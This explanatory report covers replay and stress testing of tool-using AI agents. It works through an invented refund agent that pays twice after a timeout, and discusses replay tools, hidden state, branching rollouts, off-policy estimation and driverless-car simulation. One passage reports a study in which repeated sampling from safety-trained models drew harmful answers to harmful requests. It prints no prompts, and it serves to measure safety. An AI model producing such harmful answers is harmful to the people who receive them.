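# Replay and Synthetic Stress Testing of Autonomous Agents on Rare Events

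## Why ordinary testing misses rare failures

Replay and synthetic stress testing are two ways to find out how an autonomous agent behaves in situations it seldom meets. An agent here is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Most agents that people now test this way are language models that call tools, which are programs that can search a database, send a message or move money. Driverless cars are agents too, and their makers faced the problem of rare failures earlier.

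A run is one attempt at one task, and its trajectory is the full sequence of observations, model outputs and actions. Developers test an agent in a harness, which is software that runs the agent, supplies its surroundings (the customer, the database, the tools) and records the trajectory. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the run failed.

Replay uses recordings of past runs. A developer either plays a run back as it happened or restores the situation at some step and lets an agent, perhaps a newer version, continue from there. Stress testing does not need a recording of the situation, because the tester creates it by deliberately introducing an adverse condition, called a stressor, such as an outage or a corrupted reply from a tool.

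The rest of this report uses a running example with invented numbers. A shop uses an agent to issue refunds. The agent reads the customer's request, checks the order and calls a payment service. In 1 of 20,000 tasks, the service sends the money but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout error. The agent should then check whether the payment went through, but in 4% of these cases it instead calls the payment service again, and the customer receives the refund twice. This gives 2 double refunds per million tasks (1/20,000 × 4/100).

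Suppose the shop tests the agent in the ordinary way, on 1,000 tasks that resemble a normal day's work. The timeout has only about a 5% chance of occurring even once, and there is a 99.8% chance that the test ends without a double payment, so the agent will almost certainly pass. At a million refunds a month, it will still make a double payment about once every two weeks.

### The arithmetic of rarity

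If an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of showing no failure, and a test of 100,000 runs still has a 37% chance.

A tester knows the number of clean runs, n, but not the failure rate, p. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would give n clean runs less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the largest failure rate not ruled out is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

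Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medicine has relied on it for decades. Medical authors first discussed it in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety evidence, and regulatory guidance now tells companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials. The same article notes that the rule can assign a side effect a higher frequency than it really has, because 3/n is an upper bound. Three hundred clean runs give an upper bound of 1% whether the true failure rate is one in a thousand or zero.

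The rule also works only if someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. Both questions apply to agents. A grader that reads only the refund agent's last message to the customer ("your refund is on its way") will mark a double payment as a success, no matter how many times the test is run.

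For the invented refund agent, ordinary testing looks like this:

| Ordinary runs | Timeouts to expect | Chance of seeing no double payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 96% |
| 300,000 | 15 | 55% |
| 1,500,000 | 75 | 5% |

Even the 300,000 runs that would support a claim of "below 1 in 100,000" are more likely than not to miss the fault. The claim would be true, but it wouldn't help the shop discover that its agent sometimes pays twice.

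In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

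That is the easier case, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20%. That requires about 96 observed deaths, whatever the rate is. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than the human rate. A safer system needs more miles of testing to measure its failure rate, because its failures are rarer.

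A decade later, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has nearly driven the first of those distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By its own figures, crashes with any reported injury occurred at a rate of 0.67 per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a statistically clear difference. Waymo counts deaths within a category of "serious injury or worse" crashes. In an earlier edition of these figures, covering 220.6 million miles, it explained that it did not yet list fatal crashes separately because the mileage was too small for statistical significance. The 271.3 million miles also combine successive versions of the software, so anyone who wanted 275 million miles on a single version would have to restart the count at each release. Developers of language-model agents, who may switch to a new model several times a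 year, have this problem to a greater degree.

One fair objection is that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues argued that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had from their precautions. Even with this approach, he wrote, strong claims remain hard to prove, and confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence that came before it. This seems right, and it means that much depends on evidence gathered before release. Replay and stress tests can supply some of that evidence.

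### Where the rarity comes from

A failure can be rare because the situation that triggers it is rare. For example, a payment service might send money but time out before confirming the payment. If this happened in 1 of 20,000 tasks, an agent that always paid again after the timeout would still pay twice in only 1 of 20,000 tasks.

A failure can also be rare in a common situation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software around it usually draws from those probabilities at random, so an agent may act differently when it sees the same screen again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety testing has mostly varied the inputs while taking only one or a few answers to each. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models, first taking the single answer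 each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then drawing 10,000 random answers to every request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Single answers also made Qwen2.5-7B look exactly as safe as the Llama model, at 1.6%, but with 10,000 answers its share was 63.9%, about ten points lower.

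These results come from small models giving single replies to openly harmful requests, which is very different from an agent handling refunds. The totals also depend on the grader, here a model trained to score harmfulness. With 10,000 tries per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. But whatever the exact percentages, an agent that does the right thing once in a given situation may not do it every time.

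Often the two combine. In the refund example, the timeout is rare, and the agent rarely responds to it by paying again. The combination can also be subtler. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So the refund agent's 4% might be an average over different cases. Perhaps the customer has already complained twice in a tenth of the timeouts, and the agent pays again in 40% of those and never in the rest. A tester who tried only short, polite conversations would then record a rate of zero.

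Suppose a developer runs each of 300 test tasks 1,000 times. Those 300,000 runs can reveal rare choices the agent makes within those tasks. But if none of the tasks includes a lost confirmation, the developer could repeat them forever without seeing a double payment. The rule of three bounds the failure rate in real use only if the test runs are a fair sample of real use, and repetitions of a short list of tasks are not.

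### Splitting the failure rate in two

Since both the situation and the choice matter, it helps to keep them apart. Divide everything that can happen to an agent into situations that don't overlap. The overall failure rate is then

**failure rate = sum over all situations of (event rate × conditional failure rate)**

The event rate is how often a situation arises in real use, and the conditional failure rate is how often the agent fails once it has arisen. For the lost confirmation, these rates are 1/20,000 and 4%. Multiplying them gives that situation's contribution to the total failure rate, and any other way the refund agent can fail adds its own term.

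Stress testing measures the conditional failure rate, which is how often the agent fails once the rare event has occurred. The tester forces a timeout in every run, so that the confirmation never arrives, and counts the double payments. Measuring the refund agent's 2-in-a-million rate to within 20% by ordinary testing would take 96 double payments, or 48 million runs. With forced timeouts, getting 96 double payments takes about 2,400 runs. Statistical methods that oversample rare cases and then correct for it can reduce the number further. The 2,400 runs cannot measure how often confirmations go missing in ordinary use, because the tester set that frequency to 100%.

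The shop has to estimate the event rate from records of real use. If it has records of two million past tasks, it can match timeout errors against the payments that actually left its account, and it should find about 100 cases without running the agent. That is enough to estimate the event rate to within about 20% as well, so the product of the two estimates is accurate to within about 28%.

Replay uses those same records and can inform both factors. Recorded tasks arrive in roughly their natural proportions, so counting them gives event rates. Restoring a recorded timeout and letting the agent continue from it gives evidence about the conditional failure rate, in a real situation that no tester had to imagine. But replay can only restore what somebody recorded. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes replaying past conversations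 with a new model before its release, makes a similar distinction. It uses replay to predict how often fairly common misbehaviour will occur, with a floor at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and says targeted tests remain necessary for situations that are very unlikely to arise. The refund agent's double payments, at 1 in 500,000 tasks, would probably fall below such a floor, although a message and a task are not the same unit. The timeouts that lead to them, at 1 in 20,000, would be well above it.

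The formula sums over all situations, but a tester can only include those that somebody has thought of or recorded. More runs of the known situations won't fix this. A missing situation adds nothing to the calculated failure rate but may add any amount to the real one, so the calculated rate is at best a lower bound on how often the agent will fail.

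## Recording a run and playing it back

The refund shop's two million past tasks should include about four double payments. If a developer finds one and wants to reproduce it, giving the agent the same request again will almost certainly fail, because a double payment is no more likely on this task than on any other.

A replay harness avoids this problem by storing the responses of the model and the payment service from the original run. It returns them to the agent's code at the right moments instead of calling either one again.

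### Where the recorder sits

Most of the software in an agent is ordinary code. Given the same inputs, the part that assembles a prompt or picks an order number out of a reply does the same thing every time. A rerun can only go differently at a boundary, which is a point where the code gets an answer from something that may answer differently next time. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, place boundaries at model calls, tool calls and routing decisions (where the software picks the next step). They call each passage through a boundary a crossing, and number the crossings of each boundary separately. The recorded double payment might look like this:

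| Crossing | Recorded answer |
|---|---|
| model[1] | Look up the order |
| check_order[1] | Order found, $60 paid |
| model[2] | Refund $60 |
| pay[1] | Timeout error |
| model[3] | Refund $60 |
| pay[2] | Sent |
| model[4] | "Your refund is on its way" |

In Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's recording tool, the developer marks each boundary function with a one-line annotation. Whenever that function runs, Chronicle saves its input, its output and details such as the model version and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. It removes secrets before storing anything. Each recording adds about 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes, which is negligible next to a model call.

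Another approach is to record the agent's network traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes agrepl, which runs the agent behind a proxy that relays and copies everything the agent sends and receives over the network. It works with agents written in any programming language and requires no changes to their code. To replay a run, agrepl starts the original command again, blocks all outgoing traffic and answers each request from the recording. Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity in 250 replays across five workloads, with the median step taking 98.3% less time than in the original run.

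Each approach can miss part of a run. In a conference talk, *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), Chawla and Koul point out that a network recorder doesn't capture a tool that runs inside the agent's own process, or a search through local files. If the refund agent reads the shop's refund policy from a local file and someone later edits the file, a network-level replay will combine old answers with a new policy. An annotation can cover the file, but only if the developer remembers to add it. Chronicle runs any unmarked call live, and its checks don't detect the omission. If the developer forgot to mark the payment function, replaying the double refund would send the customer more money. Blocking outgoing traffic prevents this, so it seems wise for an agent that moves money, even when the recording relies on annotations.

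A recorder has to cover the tools as well as the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a system that answered every model call from the record in all ten test scenarios but could not substitute recorded tool replies. Only 2 of 10 tool-using workloads ran to completion.

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) recommends storing both the settings the developer requested and the settings the software actually sent to the model. His own logs listed a temperature of zero (the setting for least randomness) for Anthropic's models, although the requests had left the temperature out. He also recommends recording each retry separately from the attempt before it, since a later success can hide an earlier failure. If a log merged the refund agent's two payment calls into one successful call, anyone reading it would miss the double payment.

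### Finding the right answer

When the agent's code reaches a boundary during replay, the harness has to find the matching record, which Chronicle does by counting the calls to each boundary. For example, the second time the code calls the payment function, it gets the second recorded answer from that function. If the code crosses a boundary more or fewer times than in the original run, replay stops with an error. Counting doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if each boundary's total stays the same. Chawla and Koul say that a lightweight order check would fix this, but the version they evaluated doesn't have one.

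A harness that only counts calls also ignores their content. If a changed agent looked up order 512 instead of order 511, the harness would still return order 511. Other tools therefore match calls by content. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that puts each request into a standard form, computes a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) and looks up the answer stored under that hash. agentape, a recorder for model and tool calls, identifies each tool call by the tool's name and a hash of its sorted arguments. It leaves out message headers by default because they contain login details that vary between machines.

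If the key includes a timestamp, no later request will match, but if it omits the order number, the agent may get the answer to a different question. Matching on content alone also fails for the double refund, because the two payment requests are identical but have different answers. Luan and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *Repair or Resample?*, returning a recorded answer only after checking the request's position in the run and its content.

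Sometimes no record matches, usually because someone has changed the agent. The cautious response is to stop the replay, which Bernstein, a tool for running agents, does by default. It also has a setting that logs a warning and calls the real model instead, but its documentation advises against turning this on throughout an automated test system. ZenML, whose software also replays agent sessions, calls the real tool by default, so replaying a session that contains a refund will refund the card again. Someone debugging a search agent may never notice this default. Users can choose recorded answers or a fixed reply instead.

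### Why full replay can't test a fix

In full replay, the harness answers every call across a boundary from the record. The developer can step through all seven crossings as often as needed, without paying for a model call or sending a refund, and see the request for the second payment in the model's output at model[3]. Full replay also tests the ordinary code between the boundaries. If someone rewrites the code that turns payment replies into text for the model, a full replay will show whether the new version still handles the recorded replies.

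But the recorded replies may be out of date. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a replay system for agent actions and defines replay fidelity as consistency within the recorded context. It does not claim that the outside world has stayed the same. A full replay will still pass even if the payment service has since changed its error format.

Suppose the developer tries to fix the fault by changing the payment function. Before sending money, the new function checks with the payment service whether the order has already been refunded, and rejects the request if it has. Full replay can't test this change. When the agent requests the second payment, the harness returns the recorded answer, "Sent", and the new function never runs. The replay ends in a double payment whether the fix is correct, broken or missing.

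Cut-point replay answers some boundary crossings from the record and runs the others live with new code. For the refund agent, the harness would answer the first five crossings from the record, so that the model makes the second payment call just as it did originally. It would then run pay[2] live, using the new function and a sandbox, which is a test copy of the payment service. The test passes if the function rejects the payment. Each run takes a few milliseconds and reproduces an event that normally happens once in 500,000 tasks. Developers can keep the test as a regression test, rerunning it after every change to make sure that the old fault hasn't returned.

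The harness answered pay[1] from the record, so no money moved in the sandbox. Unless the developer adds the first payment to the sandbox by hand, the new function will find no earlier refund and will pay, and the test will reject a correct fix. Chawla and Koul acknowledge the general problem that a record contains the inputs and outputs at a boundary but not the side effects inside it.

The timeout may also cause trouble. Payment software often reports a timeout by raising an exception, an error that interrupts the program, and Chronicle can't yet reproduce a recorded exception at a boundary where it supplies recorded responses. The shop would first have to convert the timeout into an ordinary return value. This is an awkward gap in a tool for replaying failures, though it doesn't look hard to close.

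The approach works less well if the developer fixes the agent's instructions instead, for example by adding "after a timeout, check before paying again". The record contains no response to the new prompt, because the model was never run on it. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) describes a tool for auditing changes to a contract-analysis system. The tool counts a replay as supported only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on, which rules out any change that needs a new model response.

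The developer could run the model live from model[3] onwards, but then the test depends on chance, and even the unfixed agent would pass 96% of the time. Ruling out a 4% failure rate with 95% confidence would take 74 clean runs in a row. Cut-point replay is therefore better for testing guards, code that blocks a bad decision, than for testing attempts to improve the decision itself.

### Six incidents and 192 altered guards

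Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six incidents that they built themselves. Each has three crossings: a model call, a tool call and another model call. In one, a customer asks to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the model enters 1,000 as the number of shares. At $190 a share, the agent sells about $190,000 of stock. In the others, the agent:

- issues a refund whose size comes from the order number
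- sends an invoice in the wrong currency
- emails too many people
- pays out to a substituted account
- deletes a production file

Chawla and Koul wrote a guard for each incident and a test that checks whether the guard blocks the action. They ran the test on the unguarded tool, the guarded tool and a version with a harmless edit. With cut-point replay, the test gave the right verdict on all three versions for all six incidents. With full replay, the same test failed all three versions every time, because full replay never ran the tool and always returned the recorded unsafe result.

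Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the guards and the tests together, so the perfect score shows that the mechanism works on cases made for it. The score isn't strong evidence beyond that, and they don't present it as such.

Chawla and Koul learned more by breaking the guards on purpose. They used mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to correct code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to produce many altered versions called mutants. A test "kills" a mutant if the test's verdict changes. Of the 192 mutants they generated from the six guarded tools, cut-point tests killed 51 and full replay killed none.

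The tests killed 51 of the 192 mutants. No test built from these recordings could have killed 110 of the 141 survivors, because these mutants changed code that the recorded input never reaches, or changed the guard without changing its decision on that input. For example, if a guard caps the size of an order and the recorded order is far above the cap, changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" makes no difference. The other 31 survivors still blocked the action but changed something that the tests deliberately don't check, such as a status label. The tests therefore killed 51 of the 82 mutants that changed behaviour on the recorded input, or 62%, and no survivor let the recorded unsafe action through.

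The 110 show the limits of testing with a single recording. If the shop's new payment function refused second refunds only above $50, it would pass the regression test, because the recorded refund was for $60. The shop could build tests from its other three double payments, but four recordings would still leave most possible inputs untested.

The models in Chronicle's benchmark were also easy to replay, since each was a simple program that always gave the same answer. Full replay reproduced every run identically 20 times, but the benchmark didn't test recording from a live model whose answers vary. It also didn't include loops, retries or several agents working together, the situations that Chawla and Koul say motivated their work. Even the refund agent's run, with its single retry, is more complicated than anything in the benchmark. Chronicle doesn't handle parallel tool calls, and it stores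 a streamed reply only in its assembled form.

### Hidden state

A replay can go wrong even if the harness matches every call, because the run may depend on hidden state, meaning something that never passed through a recorded boundary. For example, if the refund agent's code reads today's date directly and refuses refunds after 30 days, a recording from March will run differently when replayed in June. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict replay mode that fails and names the event when a step reads the clock, and a permissive mode that lets the step pass. The early-stage recorder agentrr avoids the problem by storing clock readings and random numbers along with the model and tool replies.

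A program usually generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Each draw takes the next number in that sequence, so a replay that restores the seed but draws one number too many will get different numbers from then on.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much this matters in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps for messages, music, payments and so on. They took 71 failed runs by a 2024 version of GPT-4o and executed the recorded code again without calling any model. They replayed each run twice with the random seed set only at the start, and twice with the seed also reset before each recorded interaction. Under their strict rule, a seeding method reproduced a run only if both replays matched the original's printed text, database changes and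 task checker verdict, including the number of tests passed.

With the seed set once, 42 of the 71 runs met the strict rule. With the seed reset before each interaction, 68 did. But the gap of 26 depended heavily on what Liu and Lu compared:

| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
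| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

(One of the 71 runs never finished replaying under either setting.)

Login tokens explain most of the gap. A token is a temporary credential that an app issues when someone logs in, and AppWorld picks its expiry time partly at random. With the seed set once, 25 replays printed a different expiry time from the original and so failed the strict rule. When Liu and Lu let these replays continue, 24 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other was the run that never finished. All 41 runs with at most one login met the strict rule under either setting. Of the 30 runs with more logins, 1 met it with the seed set once and 27 met it with the seed reset. These 30 runs also tended to be longer and to use more apps, so logins may not be the only cause.

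Which row of the table matters depends on what the replay is for. A developer who wants to know what a failed run did to the databases can ignore the expiry times. But if a live agent takes over partway through, it will read the printed text and may react to it. With the seed set once, four runs ended with the right printed text and verdict but different data in the phone app, including different password-reset codes.

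Replays that meet even the strict rule can differ in important ways. One run, with 20 logins, met the rule whether the seed was set once or reset each time. The replay produced 20 different tokens in the first case and the same token 20 times in the second, but the agent's code had printed only the first token, so the text matched either way. Liu and Lu then added a short program to the end of each replay that logged out and tried to use the first token to change a playlist. Logging out cancelled only the latest token, so the first still worked when the tokens were different, but the app refused the change when they were all the same. Comparing databases could not have revealed this difference, because the app keeps its list of cancelled tokens outside them.

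Liu and Lu chose this run because it was revealing, and they wrote the extra program themselves, so it can't show how often such things happen. They note that a harness that compared the full contents of each request might have detected the different tokens. When they replayed 12 runs from a second test environment, BFCL, they found no discrepancies, although most of the calls in those runs were simple file operations.

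Something similar could hide the refund agent's fault. The shop's code might attach a random reference number to each payment, and the payment service might ignore a second request with the same number. If a developer reran the recorded code against a sandbox and reset the seed before each step, both payments would get the same number. The sandbox would ignore the second, and the replay would not show the double payment. That setting reproduced the most runs in AppWorld, but it would be the wrong one here, and Liu and Lu warn against treating it as a general rule.

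Anyone claiming replay fidelity should therefore state what they compared and when. In AppWorld, exporting the databases after the task checker had run, instead of before, would have cut the number of runs that met the strict rule from 42 to 35, or from 68 to 58 with the seed reset. The counts would have dropped because the checker had redirected the export function to different databases. The original data were intact.

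### The same decision by a different path

Comparing an agent's behaviour across runs raises the same problem. Khatchadourian uses "replay" more loosely than Chawla and Koul, to mean running the agent live several times on the same case and then comparing the records. His data cover 2,957 runs on two made-up financial tasks with 50 cases each. In one task, the agent decides whether to fix a faulty data record, escalate it to a human or quarantine it. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%.

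An agent can also repeat its sequence of tools but reach a different decision. In the other task, sorting compliance alerts, the open model GPT-OSS 20B did this in three cases. Overall, it repeated its sequence of tools in 92% of cases and its decision in 86%.

Both kinds of percentage depend on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs in only 43%. Khatchadourian ran models on outside services three times per case and models on local machines eight times, so his figures for Claude and GPT-OSS are not directly comparable.

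Two runs can take different paths and be equally good, since two lookups may work equally well in either order. But in one case, a trade record with a negative price, the recorded decision was quarantine in all three runs, while Claude called the tool for escalating to a human only in the first. Comparing only the decisions would miss this difference. Claude also may not have chosen quarantine each time, because the software recorded "quarantine" whenever it couldn't find a valid decision in the model's reply, and the logs don't show when that happened.

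The software package *replay* (2026) finds where two recorded sessions diverge by comparing only their tool calls. Comparing the wording of replies would be too strict, because two runs that do the same work almost always word things differently.

Khatchadourian lists five levels at which one can compare two runs. Applied to the refund agent, they give the following results when one run is an ordinary refund and the other a double payment:

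| What one compares | Does the double payment look different? |
|---|---|
| Final decision | No, both runs end with "refund issued" |
| Set of tools used | No, both use check_order and pay |
| Sequence of tools | Yes, pay appears twice |
| Sequence with arguments | Yes, and both payments are for the same order |
| Sequence with arguments and results | Yes, and the first payment shows a timeout |

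Even the most detailed level of recording can't show whether the customer received the money twice. If the first payment had failed, the agent would have seen the same timeout, and its second payment would have produced the same record. To tell a double refund from a successful retry, the shop has to check which payments left its account.

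## When the agent leaves the recorded path

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a newer model and wants to know whether the agent still pays twice after a timeout. A developer loads the recording of the double payment and lets the new model take over after the timeout. The new agent queries the payment service to check whether the first payment went through. The recording contains no response to this query because the old agent didn't make it in that run. The next recorded response is "Sent", which belongs to a second payment that the new agent never made.

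An agent's action determines what it observes next, so a recording describes the agent's surroundings only while the agent acts as it did in the original run. If the harness returned "Sent" anyway, the new agent would probably conclude, correctly in this case, that the first payment had gone through, and finish. But the shop will also have recordings in which the first payment failed and the old agent was right to try again. In those, the same reply would lead the new agent to promise the customer a refund that nobody had sent.

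Engineers call a test open-loop if the agent's actions don't affect its surroundings, and closed-loop if they do. Full replay is open-loop, which is misleading unless the agent's decisions also come from the record.

### Branching rollouts

In a branching rollout, the harness restores a recorded run to a chosen step and lets an agent continue from there in a live environment. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) used this technique to measure how far runs depart from the record when a different model takes over. This matters for testing routers, which send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Some routers now pick a model at every step of an agent's run, but developers usually test them on logged outputs, which assumes that the rest of the run would be the same whichever model was picked.

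Gonuguntla had agents fix software bugs from a standard benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by typing commands into a terminal. The two models were small and large versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Each test had four steps:

1. One model works on a bug until it finishes or has used its 50 steps.
2. The harness picks a point 30% or 70% of the way through that run, starts a fresh copy of the environment and executes the recorded commands up to that point.
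3. The other model receives the recorded conversation and continues live. This is the swap.
4. The original model also continues live from the same point. This is the control.

Since a model may act differently the second time anyway, only the extra divergence in the swap is due to the new model. About 900 runs yielded 717 continuations to compare with the originals. The table gives the share of the remaining recorded actions that the continuation repeated before it first did something different:

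| Original run | Who continues | From 30% | From 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | Small model (control) | 27% | 63% |
| Small model | Large model (swap) | 3% | 34% |
| Large model | Large model (control) | 74% | 86% |
| Large model | Small model (swap) | 8% | 39% |

After an early swap, the first action differed from the record in 74% of cases when the large model took over and in 77% when the small model did. In the matching controls, the rates were 35% and 6%, respectively.

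The measure compares commands as exact text and ignores everything after the first difference, so a model that listed the same files with a slightly different command would invalidate the rest of the record. Gonuguntla also counted how many actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one run into the other. After early swaps, this was about 90% of the actions or more, compared with 67% in the small model's controls and 23% in the large model's. This count also requires exact text, but a single reworded command adds only one edit, so the high percentages after early swaps mean the two runs were mostly different.

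Some swaps also changed the result. In three, the large model fixed a bug that the small model had failed to fix, and in two, the small model failed to fix a bug that the large model had fixed. None of the 359 controls changed the result.

Gonuguntla then checked whether logs could predict such results. For each swap, a simple evaluator looked up whether the model taking over had fixed the same bug in its own run, and predicted the same outcome. It was right in 97–100% of cases, but only because almost every run failed. It missed all three successes, which were the large model's, and predicted two others that never happened. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five.

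Five cases is a very small sample, and the three missed successes came from only two bugs. The models solved 0–3% of the bugs, on one benchmark and with one simple agent program. Both models were quantised, meaning their internal numbers were rounded to save memory. Two highly capable models might well reach the same fix by different routes, in which case a log of one could help predict the other's outcome even after their actions diverged. Gonuguntla doesn't claim to have shown that replay ranks routers wrongly. The better-supported finding is that most of the record stops applying almost immediately, whether or not the agent eventually succeeds.

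All of these runs used temperature zero, yet the small model departed from its own record in 90–96% of the controls and the large model in only about half. The two used different rounding formats (FP8 for the small model and AWQ for the large one), and Gonuguntla concludes that determinism at temperature zero depends on how a model is served. Since the models also differ in size, the experiment can't show how much the format contributes. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes such variation to hosted services that process requests in batches, because the batch size changes how the arithmetic rounds. Without the control, a tester would have blamed the new model for differences that the old one also produces.

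For each of its 100 or so recorded timeouts, the refund shop could set up a sandbox in which the first payment has already gone out, then let the old and new agents continue from there. Telling a 4% rate of double payments from a 1% rate takes roughly 420 continuations with each agent, or about four per recorded timeout.

Branching should start from all the timeouts, not only the four that ended in a double payment. If, as in the earlier example, the old agent pays again only when the customer has already complained twice, then all four double payments involve such customers. Branching only from those four would give the old agent a failure rate of 40% instead of 4%.

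### Correcting old records by calculation

Live continuations cost money and need a sandbox, so it would be convenient to correct the old records with arithmetic instead. Off-policy evaluation, a family of methods from reinforcement learning, attempts this. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, usually with some randomness. The basic method estimates how a new policy would perform from runs of an old one, by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of a run is

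**w = product over all steps t of π_new(a_t | h_t) / π_old(a_t | h_t)**

Here h_t is everything the agent had seen before step t, a_t is the action it took, and π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new and old agents would take that action. The estimated failure rate is the average of w × f over all recorded runs, where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The payment service's probabilities cancel out because it responds to a given action in the same way whichever agent took it.

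Reweighting works well when there is only one decision. In 100 recorded timeouts, the old agent paid again 4 times and checked 96 times. If the new agent has a 1% chance of paying again in the same situations, each recorded double payment gets a weight of 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. The estimated failure rate is then 4 × 0.25/100 = 1%, which matches the new agent's assumed rate.

Over many decisions, weighting becomes unreliable because a few unusual records largely determine the estimate. For example, in a 50-step run, the old agent might have a 90% chance of taking the usual action at each step and a 10% chance of taking an alternative, while the new agent's chances are 80% and 20%. Every usual action multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, and every alternative multiplies it by 0.2/0.1 = 2. A typical recorded run has 5 alternatives and a weight of about 0.16. A typical run of the new agent has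 10 alternatives and a weight of about 9, but only 2.5% of the old agent's runs have 10 or more.

A common approximation says that n weighted records are worth n divided by the average of w². For a single step in this example, that average is 0.8²/0.9 + 0.2²/0.1 = 1.111. If the steps are independent, the average for 50 steps is 1.111^50, or about 194, so 1,000 recorded runs are worth about 5 runs of the new agent. The loss grows quickly as the agents move apart:

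| How often the new agent takes the alternative | Worth of 1,000 records, 1 step | Worth of 1,000 records, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (same as the old agent) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15% | 973 | 254 |
| 20% | 900 | 5 |
| 30% | 692 | 0.00001 |

One refinement weights each outcome only by the steps that came before it, since later actions can't have influenced it. This helps if the failure happens early. "Doubly robust" methods combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, which can reduce the variance if the model is good.

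The refund agent makes only four decisions per run, so this problem would mostly not affect it, but coverage would still be a problem. The formula requires the old agent to have had some chance of taking every action the new agent might take. If the shop gives the new agent a tool for cancelling pending payments, which the old agent never had, no record contains a cancellation, and no weight can make up for the missing data.

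Free text causes the same problem even when the agent has no new tools. Suppose the old agent wrote a 50-word message, and the new agent would have chosen each of those words with half the old agent's probability. The ratio for that one step is 1/2^50, or about one in a quadrillion. The new agent may be just as likely to send a message with the same meaning, but the formula compares exact wordings. A tester could treat all replies that lead to the same tool call as one action, which would have worked for the timeout. But the wording stays in the conversation and may affect what the agent does later.

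Gonuguntla raises both obstacles and leaves designing better estimators to future work. Checking any such estimator would still require branching rollouts, because they show what the new agent actually does.

### Traffic that doesn't react

Developers of driverless cars met this problem earlier, because they also had large archives of recordings. nuPlan, a public simulator built on 1,300 hours of real driving, can test a planner (the software that decides where the car goes) in three ways. In the open-loop test, the simulator replays the whole recording and measures how closely the planner's intended path matches the human driver's. In the two closed-loop tests, the planner steers the simulated car for 15 seconds and is scored on collisions, progress, comfort and other measures. The surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements in one closed-loop test and react to the car in the other.

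Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on all three tests, each scored out of 100:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, a simple rule for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, trained to predict the human's path | 86 | 50 | 54 |
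| PDM-Closed, which tries out 15 variants of IDM | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid, a combination of the last two | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

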